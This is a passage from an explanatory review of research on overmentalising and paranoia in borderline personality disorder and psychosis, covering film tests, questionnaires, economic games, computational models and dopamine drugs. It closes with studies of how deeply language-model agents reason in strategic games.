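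The MASC is also reasonably consistent. Somma and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who give a certain kind of answer to one question tend to give it to the others too. It was 0.78 for excessive answers, 0.91 for reduced ones and 0.94 for absent ones. But an alpha of 0.78 leaves a margin of error of nearly four answers either way on one patient's score, while the inpatients with and without borderline personality disorder differed by fewer than three on average. The test is therefore better at comparing groups than at assessing one person. Consistency also doesn't show what the answers have in common, because people who expected hostility in every scene would be just as consistent as people who always overcomplicated things.

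No fixed number of excessive answers marks someone as an overmentaliser. The Italian pupils gave 10.0, far more than the 5.8 given by the Norwegian women with borderline personality disorder. Age may be one reason. Uzar, Dmitrzak-Węglarz and Słopień (2023), in *Mentalizing in Adolescents with Borderline Personality Disorder*, note that overmentalising and undermentalising may be a normal part of adolescence, as teenagers learn to deal with more complicated relationships. Language and culture could matter too. The actors speak German, most other countries use a dubbed version, and all four characters are white Europeans. McLaren and colleagues could not test whether ethnicity affects scores, because only seven of their 36 studies reported it.

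#### Emotion and certainty

Sharp and Vanwoerden (2015), in *Hypermentalizing in Borderline Personality Disorder*, argue that people with the disorder overmentalise mainly when they are upset. They propose that we understand other people by combining fast, automatic impressions with slower, deliberate reasoning. Strong emotion makes this hard for people with borderline personality disorder, so they rely too heavily on one or the other. This could explain why patients do well on tests that use photographs of eyes, which are simple and not very upsetting, but overmentalise in more complex situations. If so, they may have a normal capacity for theory of mind but lose control of it under stress.

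The MASC is a weak test of this explanation because few people get very upset watching strangers cook. McLaren and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that this may be why the test doesn't distinguish borderline personality disorder from other conditions. They recommend tests in which participants imagine themselves in the situation.

Sharp and Vanwoerden illustrate overmentalising with a woman whose friend declines a dinner invitation, saying she is already busy. The woman decides that the friend is avoiding her because of a birthday party she missed several years ago, and that the friend is oversensitive and unforgiving. Many people might briefly wonder about the party, but the woman mistakenly treats this possibility as a fact.

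The MASC instructs participants to guess if they aren't sure, so its scores don't distinguish hesitant guesses from firm convictions. Sharp and Vanwoerden cite a study that did ask about confidence. Patients with borderline personality disorder judged photographs of eyes as accurately as healthy people, but were more confident in their answers.

### Questionnaires and the problem of uncertainty

A 2025 questionnaire by Sharp and colleagues asks people how certain they are when they read the minds of those who matter most to them. They rate its 26 statements three times, once each for their parents, a romantic partner and their closest friend. The researchers tested it on 364 adolescents. On the parent version, those with borderline personality disorder scored 60.6 out of a possible 104, those with other psychiatric conditions 48.6, and healthy adolescents 38.4.

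Some of this difference may come from the wording of the statements. One is about easily losing control with one's parents when one's feelings are hurt. That describes the unstable emotions and impulsiveness that define the disorder, so borderline patients would tend to agree with it whether or not they overinterpreted their parents' thoughts. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 83 per cent of the borderline patients were female, compared with 47 per cent of the other patients.

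The questionnaire correlates only weakly with the MASC. Among 745 university students, the correlation between the parent version and excessive answers was 0.14, so each accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The closest-friend version correlated somewhat more strongly with excessive answers, at 0.22, but it correlated nearly as strongly with reduced and absent ones. Sharp and colleagues recommend the parent version because, of the three kinds of wrong answer, it was significantly related only to excessive ones.

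But the students' average numbers of correct, excessive, reduced and absent mind-reading answers on the MASC add up to only 26, although the test has 45 questions. Students who gave more correct answers also gave more of every kind of wrong answer, which couldn't happen if they had all answered every question. Many of them must have left much of the online test blank. The scores therefore partly measure how many questions each student answered, and provide little evidence about whether the questionnaire and the film measure the same thing.

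*Mentalization, Emotional Dysregulation, and Emotion-Related Impulsivity in Young Adults* (Mungo, Delhaye and Hein, 2026) compared 45 people with borderline personality disorder and 121 without it, all aged 16 to 25. They completed the eight-item Reflective Functioning Questionnaire, which scores certainty and uncertainty about mental states separately. The people with the disorder were more uncertain, even after the researchers adjusted for anxiety, depression and other clinical differences. After these adjustments, the disorder was not linked to certainty, which researchers had originally proposed as a sign of overmentalising.

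People with higher uncertainty scores were also more likely to act rashly when upset. Mungo and colleagues consider the uncertainty score better supported than the certainty score, but they don't conclude that the patients never overmentalise. Psychologists have questioned whether the certainty score measures overmentalising.

The two questionnaires also classify doubt differently. Sharp and colleagues' questionnaire includes the statement "I often second-guess myself when interacting with my parents" and counts agreement as overmentalising. Researchers who use the Reflective Functioning Questionnaire usually interpret uncertainty as undermentalising. A young woman who is constantly unsure of her own feelings could therefore seem to have too much theory of mind on one questionnaire and too little on the other.

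Uzar and colleagues report that adolescents with borderline personality disorder tend to overinterpret others and also have difficulty understanding their own inner states. Someone who can't tell why she feels hurt may become too sure that a friend meant to hurt her.

### Are psychosis and autism opposites?

Crespi and Badcock propose that autism and psychosis are opposite extremes of mentalising. If so, autistic people taking the MASC should mostly give answers that show reduced or absent mentalising, while people with psychosis should mostly give answers that show excessive mentalising.

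Neither autistic people nor people with schizophrenia fit the prediction well. McLaren and colleagues report that in several studies, autistic people gave more excessive answers than healthy people did. In one, with 48 participants, the correlation was 0.36, higher than the average for borderline personality disorder. As Langdon and Brock argued, both groups tend to make mistakes in both directions. The Norwegian women with schizophrenia gave more reduced answers than excessive ones, and the German patients saw too little intention in the triangles.

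Excessive and reduced mentalising also seem to be separate tendencies, at least in a sample that excluded people with autism or active psychosis. Among the adolescents in the 2011 study, the correlation between excessive and reduced answers was only 0.04. If the two were opposite ends of a single scale, people who often made one kind of mistake would seldom make the other.

The proposal could still be correct despite some of this evidence. If autistic people often guess when they don't understand a scene, some of their guesses will be excessive by chance. Averages for schizophrenia also combine patients with severe delusions and patients who are mainly withdrawn and unmotivated, and these groups may make opposite mistakes. The link between excessive answers and positive symptoms modestly supports this possibility, but the proposal would then apply to particular symptoms and not to schizophrenia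 as a whole.

Fuchs and colleagues describe an alternative by Abu-Akel, which distinguishes between what people know about minds and how they apply that knowledge. Some people may lack an understanding of other minds, others may have that understanding but be unable to use it, and others may generate too many ideas about what people are thinking. People in the last group may just be worse at discarding ideas that don't fit, without understanding minds any better than other people do.

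### Relationships and daily life

Sharp and Vanwoerden report that people with borderline personality disorder have more break-ups, more conflict with friends and family, and less satisfying marriages than other people. Overmentalising is a plausible reason, but the studies they cite compare people with and without the disorder, so they don't show that the patients who overmentalise most have the worst relationships. Unstable relationships are also one of the criteria for the diagnosis, so some of the difference follows from how the disorder is defined.

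There is even less evidence about daily functioning. In schizophrenia, theory of mind predicts daily functioning better than general cognitive abilities do, but this research concerns overall theory of mind ability, not overmentalising. In the Norwegian study, clinicians rated the daily functioning of the two groups of patients about equally, although the women with schizophrenia understood the film much less well. The two groups had given nearly equal numbers of excessive answers, so overmentalising may matter more in daily life than accuracy does, but this is little more than a guess because so many other things affect how well a patient copes.

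Sharp and colleagues proposed in 2011 that overmentalising makes emotions harder to control, which produces borderline symptoms. They estimated that this difficulty accounted for 43.5 per cent of the link between overmentalising answers and borderline traits. But they measured everything within the same two weeks, so they could not tell which came first. The correlations would fit equally well if emotional turmoil made people overmentalise, and a history of abuse could also cause both. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish the direction, and suspect that each problem makes the other worse.

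Other people's reactions could form part of such a circle. Suppose the woman whose friend was too busy for dinner accuses that friend of being unforgiving. The friend may well turn down the next invitation to avoid her, and the woman's suspicion will then be correct. A researcher who first met them at that point could not tell whether the woman's suspicion or her friend's unfriendliness came first.

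## Paranoia studied with games and computational models

In a repeated game, researchers can program one of the players, so they know whether the other player's suspicion is justified. They can rarely know this in a real quarrel, such as the one between the woman and the friend who turned down her invitation.

Computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models to explain mental disorders, adds a way to estimate what the suspicious player believes. Instead of marking someone's answers about characters in a story, researchers write a model that turns beliefs into choices. They then look for the settings that make the person's actual choices most likely:

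$$\hat{\vartheta}=\arg\max_{\vartheta}\;\prod_{t}P(c^{t}\mid h^{t-1},\vartheta)$$

Here $c^t$ is the person's choice in round $t$, $h^{t-1}$ is everything that happened before that round, and $\vartheta$ stands for the settings, such as how strongly the person expects harm. Suppose someone in the iterated ultimatum game accepts an offer of 0.1 three times. If each acceptance has a probability of 90 per cent under a DoM(2) model and 20 per cent under a DoM(0) model, the three acceptances are about 91 times more likely under the DoM(2) model.

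But a bored player who wanted to go home might also accept the offers. If the researchers have no model of a bored player, the DoM(2) model will still fit best. Much like the simulated receiver, the researchers can then only pick the best of several wrong descriptions.

The choice of model also limits what researchers can find. In their review of models of social representation, Barnby and colleagues distinguish shallow models, which describe what a person believes about a partner, from hierarchical models, which include the partner's beliefs about the person. Only hierarchical models can estimate how deeply a person reasons, and Alon and colleagues note that few researchers have applied them to paranoia or borderline personality disorder. Most of the evidence is therefore about how suspicious people are and how they learn.

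### Trust in people with psychosis

In a trust game, an investor gives some money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. In *To trust or not to trust*, Fett, Shergill and colleagues (2012) compared patients with psychosis, healthy relatives of patients and other healthy people in the role of investor. Everyone had €10 to invest in each round. They played five rounds without learning what the trustee returned, then five with a new trustee whose earlier record they had seen, and finally ten with another trustee whose repayments they saw after each round.

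Patients and relatives both initially invested less than the other healthy people, although lower general intelligence explained part of the difference. Relatives adjusted their investments once they knew a trustee's record or saw the repayments, but patients didn't respond to either.

*Trust and psychosis* (Prasannakumar, Kumar and Rao, 2023) reviewed ten trust-game studies and also found that patients showed less initial trust than healthy people, by 0.39 standard deviations. Patients' relatives barely differed from healthy people.

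It is less clear whether patients can learn to trust. *Learning to trust* reports that people at high risk of psychosis or in a first episode still learn from a partner's behaviour, unlike chronic patients. *The influence of trial by trial feedback on trust* (2022) compared 102 first-episode patients and 43 chronic patients with 39 healthy people, and found that the patients responded less to positive feedback.

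If paranoid people reason too deeply, they should do badly with honest partners but not with deceptive ones. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* describes one such result, in which chronic patients invested less than healthy people in a cooperative partner but about the same in a deceptive one. Patients in the early stages of psychosis, however, came to trust cooperative partners about as much as healthy people did, while their trust in deceptive partners fell less. They had also trusted less to begin with, so their trust had less room to fall.

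Neither result shows how deeply the patients reasoned. An investor who thinks the trustee is greedy can decide to keep the money with only DoM(0) reasoning. In early psychosis, low trust was also associated with negative symptoms, such as a lack of motivation, so some patients may have invested little because they weren't interested in the other player.

Brain scans haven't settled the matter either. Chronic patients had less activity than healthy people in the right temporo-parietal junction when the trustee responded, while people at high risk of psychosis had more activity there when they invested with an unfair partner. Activity in this region also isn't specific to mentalising, as Buergi and colleagues point out.

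### Greed or intent to harm

A low investment could mean that someone expects greed or malice, or dislikes risk. To separate greed from malice, researchers use the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. In *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) had 3,229 people judge how much a dictator had acted out of self-interest and how much out of a wish to harm. People with more paranoid thoughts saw more intent to harm, even when the dictator had shared fairly.

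In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022) studied how such judgements change. They analysed results from 693 UK adults with no psychiatric diagnosis, whose paranoia they had measured a week before the experiment. In each of 20 rounds, a partner received 10 points and either split them equally or kept them all. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the partner wanted to earn points and how much the partner wanted to reduce the participant's bonus. Some partners were mostly fair for the first ten rounds and then mostly unfair, and the others did the reverse.

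Participants who were more paranoid rated their partner's intent to harm higher, and changed these ratings less when the partner's behaviour changed. Their ratings of self-interest did not differ from other participants'. A general tendency to expect the worst of people should have raised both ratings.

To explain the ratings, Barnby and colleagues fitted a model in which participants start with a belief about how harmful and how selfish people are, and revise it after every decision. Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision of mental state inferences and self-relevance*, set out the updating rule, which is as follows apart from a small constant:

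$$p^{t}(H,S)\;\propto\;\Bigl[P(a^{t}\mid H,S)\;p^{t-1}(H,S)\Bigr]^{1/u}$$

$H$ is the partner's intent to harm, $S$ is the partner's self-interest, and $a^t$ is what the partner did. If $u$ is 1, this is Bayes' rule. A larger $u$ describes someone who thinks that people's actions reveal little about their motives.

Suppose a partner is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and harmful partners are twice as likely to keep all the points. After a partner has kept the points five times, someone with a $u$ of 1 is 97 per cent sure the partner is harmful. Someone with a $u$ of 2 is 59 per cent sure after the first time and never gets beyond 67 per cent. If harmless partners are twice as likely to share, that person's suspicion also never falls below 33 per cent, however many fair splits the partner makes, so he remains unsure whether any partner is harmful.

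More paranoid participants had a higher $u$, as in an earlier study with a similar game, *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*. They also started with a stronger belief in harmful intent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were not generally slower to revise their beliefs about a partner who changed. However, they tended to attribute the change to the partner's self-interest rather than to his intent to harm. When an unfair partner began to share, they could decide that he had become less greedy but still meant them harm.

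The same people also played a card game without a partner. They chose among three cards that paid out 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, and the odds changed halfway through the 60 rounds. More paranoid participants chose more randomly, and after the change they picked the worst card more often. The correlation between paranoia and randomness was weak, at 0.16. Participants' average paranoia score was far below the usual clinical level, so patients with delusions might respond differently.

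Paranoid people may differ in what they enjoy as well as in what they believe. In *Social Reward, Punishment, and Prosociality in Paranoia*, Raihani, Martinez-Gatell and colleagues (2020) surveyed and tested 2,004 people in the United States. More paranoid participants reported enjoying hostile interactions more and helpful ones less. Someone with these tastes might refuse to cooperate even with a partner they had judged correctly.

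None of these experiments can show that paranoid people reason too deeply, because suspecting that a dictator wants to reduce your bonus only requires you to consider what he wants, not what he thinks you believe. The dictator also never sees the ratings, so participants have no reason to disguise their suspicions.

### What a dopamine-blocking drug changes

Most antipsychotic drugs block the brain's D2 and D3 receptors, which respond to dopamine. To see how this might reduce paranoia, Barnby, Bell and colleagues gave 28 healthy men haloperidol (an antipsychotic), L-DOPA (which the body turns into dopamine) and a placebo, each on a different day. Neither the men nor the researchers knew which was which. Each day the men played six rounds against each of three dictators, who had 10p to divide per round. One dictator always shared it, one shared it half the time, and one always kept it.

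On haloperidol, the men saw less intent to harm and more self-interest than on the placebo. *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, an earlier report on the experiment, found that L-DOPA did not increase suspicion and changed judgements of harm only for the fair dictator, where it reduced them. The dose may have been too low, but the result does not support the simple idea that more dopamine means more suspicion.

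The model suggests that haloperidol changed how the men learned, but it did not significantly change their initial expectation of harm. On haloperidol, a dictator's behaviour influenced their beliefs about harm much more (effect size 1.20), and they carried over more of what they had learned from one dictator to the next. The average correlation between their judgements of greed and harm was 0.03 on the placebo and -0.22 on haloperidol, so on the drug they were more inclined to see greed as an alternative to malice.

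Barnby and colleagues offer two explanations that could both be true. Haloperidol may make other people's actions seem less relevant to oneself, or it may reduce the depth of recursive mentalising. They did not measure depth but propose testing the idea with hierarchical models. The experiment is evidence that blocking dopamine makes beliefs about harm more flexible, at least in healthy men.

Another experiment with haloperidol suggests a less specific effect. In *Disruption of dopamine D2/D3 system function impairs the human ability to understand*, 33 healthy adults watched animated triangles after taking haloperidol or a placebo. Haloperidol made them worse at recognising when one triangle was trying to affect the other's state of mind, and also when it was only following the other. If the drug removed only the deepest layers of mentalising, it should not have impaired the simpler judgements.

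### Borderline personality disorder without excess depth

Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, used a hierarchical model to reanalyse trust games in which 93 healthy investors each played ten rounds with a trustee. Fifty-five of the trustees had borderline personality disorder and 38 did not. In the second half of the game, investors gave considerably less money to trustees with the disorder.

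An earlier version of the model couldn't reproduce the way cooperation suddenly broke down, so Hula and colleagues let players become irritated. An irritated player doesn't plan ahead, feels no guilt and disregards everything learned about the partner. The player's policy is a mixture of a calm one and an irritated one:

$$\pi=(1-v)\,\pi_{\text{calm}}+v\,\pi_{\text{irritated}}$$

The weight $v$ starts at 0. It rises by a fixed amount each time the partner does worse than expected, up to 1, and falls by the same amount when the partner does better. If an investor's irritation moves in steps of 0.5, the irritated policy takes over after two stingy repayments. In one simulation, a trustee who knew that investors could get irritated made a generous repayment after the first sign of trouble, and investments recovered. A trustee who didn't know this carried on as before, and investments stayed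 low until the end.

Hula and colleagues fitted the model to the real players and found that trustees with borderline personality disorder felt less guilt on average and were more often unaware that investors could get irritated. Given how many comparisons they made, either difference could easily be due to chance. But 60 per cent of the trustees with the disorder lacked guilt, awareness of irritation or both, compared with 29 per cent of the others, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers defined the combined group only after seeing the separate results, so the finding needs confirmation in new data.

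A trustee who doesn't realise that an investor is getting annoyed attributes too little to him, so this is not overmentalising. The model estimated each player's depth of mentalising, but Hula and colleagues' comparisons between patients and healthy trustees focused on guilt, irritation and planning. The comparisons don't rule out a difference in depth, though they show that cooperation can collapse without one.

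Newer work doesn't suggest that people with borderline personality disorder mentalise too deeply either. In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people with the disorder and 53 without it to predict how a stranger would divide points. The stranger's preferences differed from the participant's about half the time. Participants with the disorder were right in 73 per cent of rounds and the others in 77 per cent. The difference was not significant, although those with the disorder had much higher paranoia scores.

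The two groups seemed to reach their predictions differently. Healthy participants started by assuming the stranger was like them, and their own later choices moved towards the stranger's. Participants with borderline personality disorder kept their views of themselves and the stranger separate. *Borderline personality symptom severity predicts reduced mentalization and affective empathy* (Louis, Rigoulot and colleagues, 2026) used an ultimatum game and linked more severe symptoms to reduced mentalising.

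### Four explanations of suspicion

Researchers have proposed at least four mechanisms that could make someone too suspicious. For each one, the table gives a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too much depth | The person credits others with more strategy than they use | Poor results with simple partners, normal results with deceivers |
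| Rigid belief in harm | The person expects malice and explains away evidence against it | Suspicion from the first round, however simple the partner |
| Noisy model of others | The person thinks that actions reveal little about motives | Slow learning about everyone, including deceivers |
| Expected volatility | The person thinks that the world keeps changing | Too much switching, with cards as well as with people |

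Barnby and colleagues' 2022 experiment supports a combination of the second and third mechanisms, since paranoid participants had a stronger belief in harm and a noisier model of their partners. Its evidence on volatility is mixed. After adjusting for general cognitive ability and other differences, the researchers found that paranoid participants abandoned winning cards more often only after the odds had changed. But the odds changed only once, which gave participants little reason to expect constant change.

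Barnby and colleagues also describe an experiment by Suthaharan and others that compared an ordinary card game with one in which a person supposedly controlled the cards. Paranoia had similar effects in both, as the volatility account predicts. But paranoid participants were more likely to believe that the cards were sabotaging them on purpose. If people attribute intentions to the cards, a card game can't show how they behave when they think no one else is involved.

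There is also a more basic objection to the depth account. Apperly (2025) argues in *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* that there is only weak evidence that people's social abilities depend on highly recursive mentalising. If people seldom use many layers in ordinary life, it would be surprising if paranoid people used too many. This doesn't rule out the depth account, because reading a snub into a friend's behaviour takes only one layer too many, which most people can manage.

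The mechanisms could also work together. Alon and colleagues expect excess depth to contribute to persecutory delusions alongside rigid beliefs and noisy models of others. Someone who expects malice has a reason to look for hidden plans, and being able to imagine many of them makes it easier to explain away kindness.

### Predictions for paranoid people and patients

Alon and colleagues propose an experiment in which people play several iterated ultimatum games of at least 12 rounds each, against computerised senders from DoM(-1) to DoM(2). By fitting their model to the responses, researchers could estimate how deeply each person reasons about each sender. Most people should adapt to the sender. The other predictions are:

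- People high in paranoia will use too much depth with simple partners, reasoning at DoM(1) against a DoM(-1) sender and at DoM(2) against a DoM(0) sender.
- They will start reasoning deeply sooner than other people, and take longer to stop when the situation becomes less competitive.
- Patients with persecutory delusions will make the same mistakes more often and more rigidly, and some may never match a simple partner's depth.
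- Drugs that block D2 and D3 receptors will reduce the tendency, both in patients and in other people.
- Against a deceptive DoM(1) sender, paranoid people and patients will do as well as anyone else.

The prediction about deceivers best distinguishes the depth account from the idea of a noisy model, since someone who learns little from other people's actions should do badly against deceivers too. It distinguishes depth less clearly from a rigid belief in harm, because expecting the worst also helps against someone trying to cheat you. Researchers would need a large sample to test the prediction, because a small one might not show a real difference.

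The simulations also don't cover the first prediction, because it concerns people who overshoot by one level instead of two. To test this prediction, researchers would have to add DoM(0) and DoM(2) senders to the model.

A brief search found no published test of these predictions, but two recent studies address related questions. *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* (2025) used an investment game with people who did and didn't have a psychotic disorder, and modelled how much they expected a partner to give back. *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia* (2026) asked people to reflect on their decisions, and used the language model GPT-4 to score how clear and structured their reflections were. The high-paranoia group scored 0.73 standard deviations lower. The scores measured how well people thought about their own choices, not how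 many layers of reasoning they used about someone else, so the result may not show whether paranoia is simply more thinking.

The rock-paper-scissors game that Buergi and colleagues used may offer a quicker test, since its programmed opponents reason at known depths. Adding a paranoia questionnaire could show whether paranoid people overestimate simple opponents. But one player's win is always the other's loss, so the game couldn't show whether they relax with a partner who has no reason to beat them.

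### What the depth account would change in treatment

Mentalization-based therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder, helps patients examine what they and other people may be thinking and feeling. If patients overmentalise, encouraging them to think harder about other minds could make matters worse. A therapist who accepted the depth account would also have them practise considering the simplest explanation, that the other person wasn't thinking about them at all. The aim would be for patients to match the depth of their reasoning to the other person, since a patient who stopped looking for hidden motives altogether would be easy to cheat.

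Patients may also have to seek evidence actively. The simulated DoM(2) receiver accepted most of a simple sender's low offers, so it never learned that rejecting them would have brought better ones. It also didn't consider that such a sender was possible. A patient who never considers that her friend might just be busy could likewise interpret every new excuse as a sign of a grudge. She would have to take the innocent explanation seriously and then do something that could confirm it, such as suggesting another evening.

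The rival mechanisms call for different kinds of help. Someone with a rigid belief that others mean harm may need many good experiences with people they distrust. Someone with a noisy model of others may benefit more from people behaving consistently. Barnby and colleagues predict that paranoid people will form a more precise picture of partners who start to behave more consistently.

Barnby and colleagues suggest that when the drug haloperidol reduces paranoia, it makes patients learn more from what others do but leaves their underlying expectation of harm in place, at least at first. Patients might then need new social experiences to change that expectation while the drug makes them easier to persuade. This suggestion is based on a study of healthy volunteers who took a single dose.

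In 2013, Sharp and colleagues found some evidence that overmentalising can fall during treatment. Adolescents in a psychiatric hospital gave fewer excessive answers on the MASC at discharge than at admission. The study had no untreated group, so the improvement could also have come from feeling calmer or from having seen the film before. The MASC also doesn't measure depth of reasoning, so fewer excessive answers wouldn't show that patients had learned to adjust it to the person in front of them. Researchers could test this by having patients play against simple and deceptive partners before and after therapy. Patients who had learned to adjust would do better with the simple partners and no worse with the deceptive ones.

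## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of people in many of these games. A model can play the same game hundreds of times without remembering its earlier attempts. Researchers can also change one sentence of its instructions, or set how deeply it reasons, which they can't do with a patient. However, a model may have learned about the game from its training text, so it may have picked up a clever move from a textbook rather than worked it out.

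### Do models play too smart?

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the number-guessing game against imaginary opponents. They recreated 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments with people and asked each model for a guess 50 times per version. The instructions described the opponents as, for example, first-year economics students, the audience of a game theory conference, or people who felt angry.

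The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. Newer models have since replaced all five. The table shows their average guesses in three versions of the game, each with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average. The winning number is two thirds of the average human guess.

| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
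|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

All the models except Llama guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these four models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. HSE University's press release about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose as a result.

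But you win this game by guessing lower than the average person. Against the undergraduates, GPT-4o's average guess was only about 3 below the winning number, while the average human guess was 12 above it. Against the first-year economics students, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude guessed slightly too high. The claim fits the results against the game theory audience better, since all the models except Llama guessed at least 5 too low. It also fits Gemini's guesses against the undergraduates, which were far too low.

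Nobody played these games out, so we don't know how often each model would have won. An average guess close to the winning number can also be misleading. When the target was half the average, Gemini's guesses averaged 13.4 and the winning number was 13.5, but the guesses had a standard deviation of 19.5, so many of them must have been far off.

It is also hard to tell what the models predicted their opponents would do, because the instructions described each model as belonging to the same group as its opponents and having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. In one version, the opponents had low scores on a test of whether people stop to question their first answer. Claude wrote that, as someone with a low score, it tended to go with its first instinct. Its guesses averaged 41.9 against these opponents and 6.7 against opponents with high scores. Claude may have been imitating the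 kind of person described in the instructions instead of predicting what such people would do. The low guesses against game theorists may also have come from imitating a game theorist.

The models did too little strategic reasoning in the two-player version, where a guess of 0 can't lose. None of them settled on 0, although a player who really was too smart for the game would have. Their average guesses ranged from 21 to 45 against a first-year student and from 10 to 46 against someone from an academic conference.

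### Why other studies find shallow reasoning

In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025), several types of model agent played the number-guessing game with each other and reasoned less deeply than people do in experiments. Their reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 1, which corresponds to DoM(-1) to DoM(0) and to guesses between 50 and 33. When they played repeatedly, though, their guesses moved towards 0, as people's do.

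The difference is partly due to the models. Lu had already circulated a version of the work in 2024, and older models tend to guess higher. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made by far the highest guesses in most versions of Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026), in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, also found that larger models play repeated games more strategically and are better at tracking what their opponents will do.

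*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied size more directly by comparing six versions of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which has also been superseded. They ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Guesses mostly fell as the models got bigger, up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model broke the pattern by guessing 44.4 almost every time.

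On the usual scale, which starts from 50, the largest model's guess of 44.4 counts as almost no reasoning about others. But starting from 100 and taking two thirds twice also gives 44.4, and these are the first two steps of the game-theoretic argument for 0. The model may therefore have reasoned further than the usual scale indicates.

The version with 3 billion parameters shows even more clearly that a guess is a poor measure of reasoning depth. When Teo stored each parameter in 8 bits, the model's guess was about 44.5. When he compressed them to 4 bits, its guess was 0.9. It is much more likely that the compression damaged the model than that it increased the model's reasoning from less than one step to about ten, as the usual scale would imply.

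Teo concludes that these models are fixed-level players, meaning that a model retrieves a depth of reasoning that its training has associated with a type of game and doesn't revise it during play. The evidence that models don't revise it comes from a different game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round on average. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, and the largest model usually kept contributing even when the round was known to be the last.

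This is good evidence that the models didn't adapt as people do, but it doesn't directly measure depth of reasoning. People may contribute less because they resent players who contribute nothing, which needn't involve deeper reasoning. The result may also be limited to small models. Teo mentions a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

The wording of the game could also affect a model's guess, because a model that recognises the game may know that textbooks give 0 as the solution. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) therefore disguised the instructions so that models would rely less on analyses they had seen in training. A low guess in a disguised game is better evidence of reasoning, though it still doesn't show whose reasoning the model had in mind.

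### Newer models against recorded players

More capable models don't necessarily win the number-guessing game more often. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models against guesses people had made on an online platform for economic games. The models saw the group's average from each earlier round and then chose a number. The table shows how often some of the models won.

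| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a typical person won. In a group of ten equally good players, each would win about a tenth of the time. But among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 won more often than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two reason at length before they answer and GPT-4.1 doesn't. OpenAI has since superseded all three.

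Overmentalising could explain this. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave models the rules, asked for a first-round guess and measured how far the guesses were from people's. GPT-5.4 and a sister model of GPT-5.6 Sol both had a distance of 35.5, the largest of any model. A model that always guesses 0 would have a distance equal to the average human guess, which was 36.7 in Nagel's experiment. The two identical scores therefore suggest that both models nearly always guessed 0. If they did, they would have lost most first rounds against people. But the models that won 8 to 10 per cent of the time could see earlier averages, so they may have lost for other reasons.

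The same models seem able to predict that people don't play this way. Huang and colleagues also asked them to describe how a whole population would play, instead of choosing one player's move. Across nine roles in games such as the ultimatum game, this reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's distance from human behaviour from 24.9 to 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that can describe other players accurately but doesn't use that information when choosing a move is in much the same position as the simulated DoM(2) receiver, which had a description of its real opponent but couldn't apply it. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was not barred from using its information.

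### When GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors

A single guess can't show whether a player adapts to its opponent, so Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two repeated games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, with 2,099 model runs and 251 people. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models have since superseded all four, but GPT-5 is still the most capable model in any of the experiments here that measured depth over many rounds.

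In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and models played the employee for 150 rounds. A computer played the employer, using a strategy that accounted for what the employee was likely to expect. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Player | Points per round | Points when asked to predict first |
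|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested |

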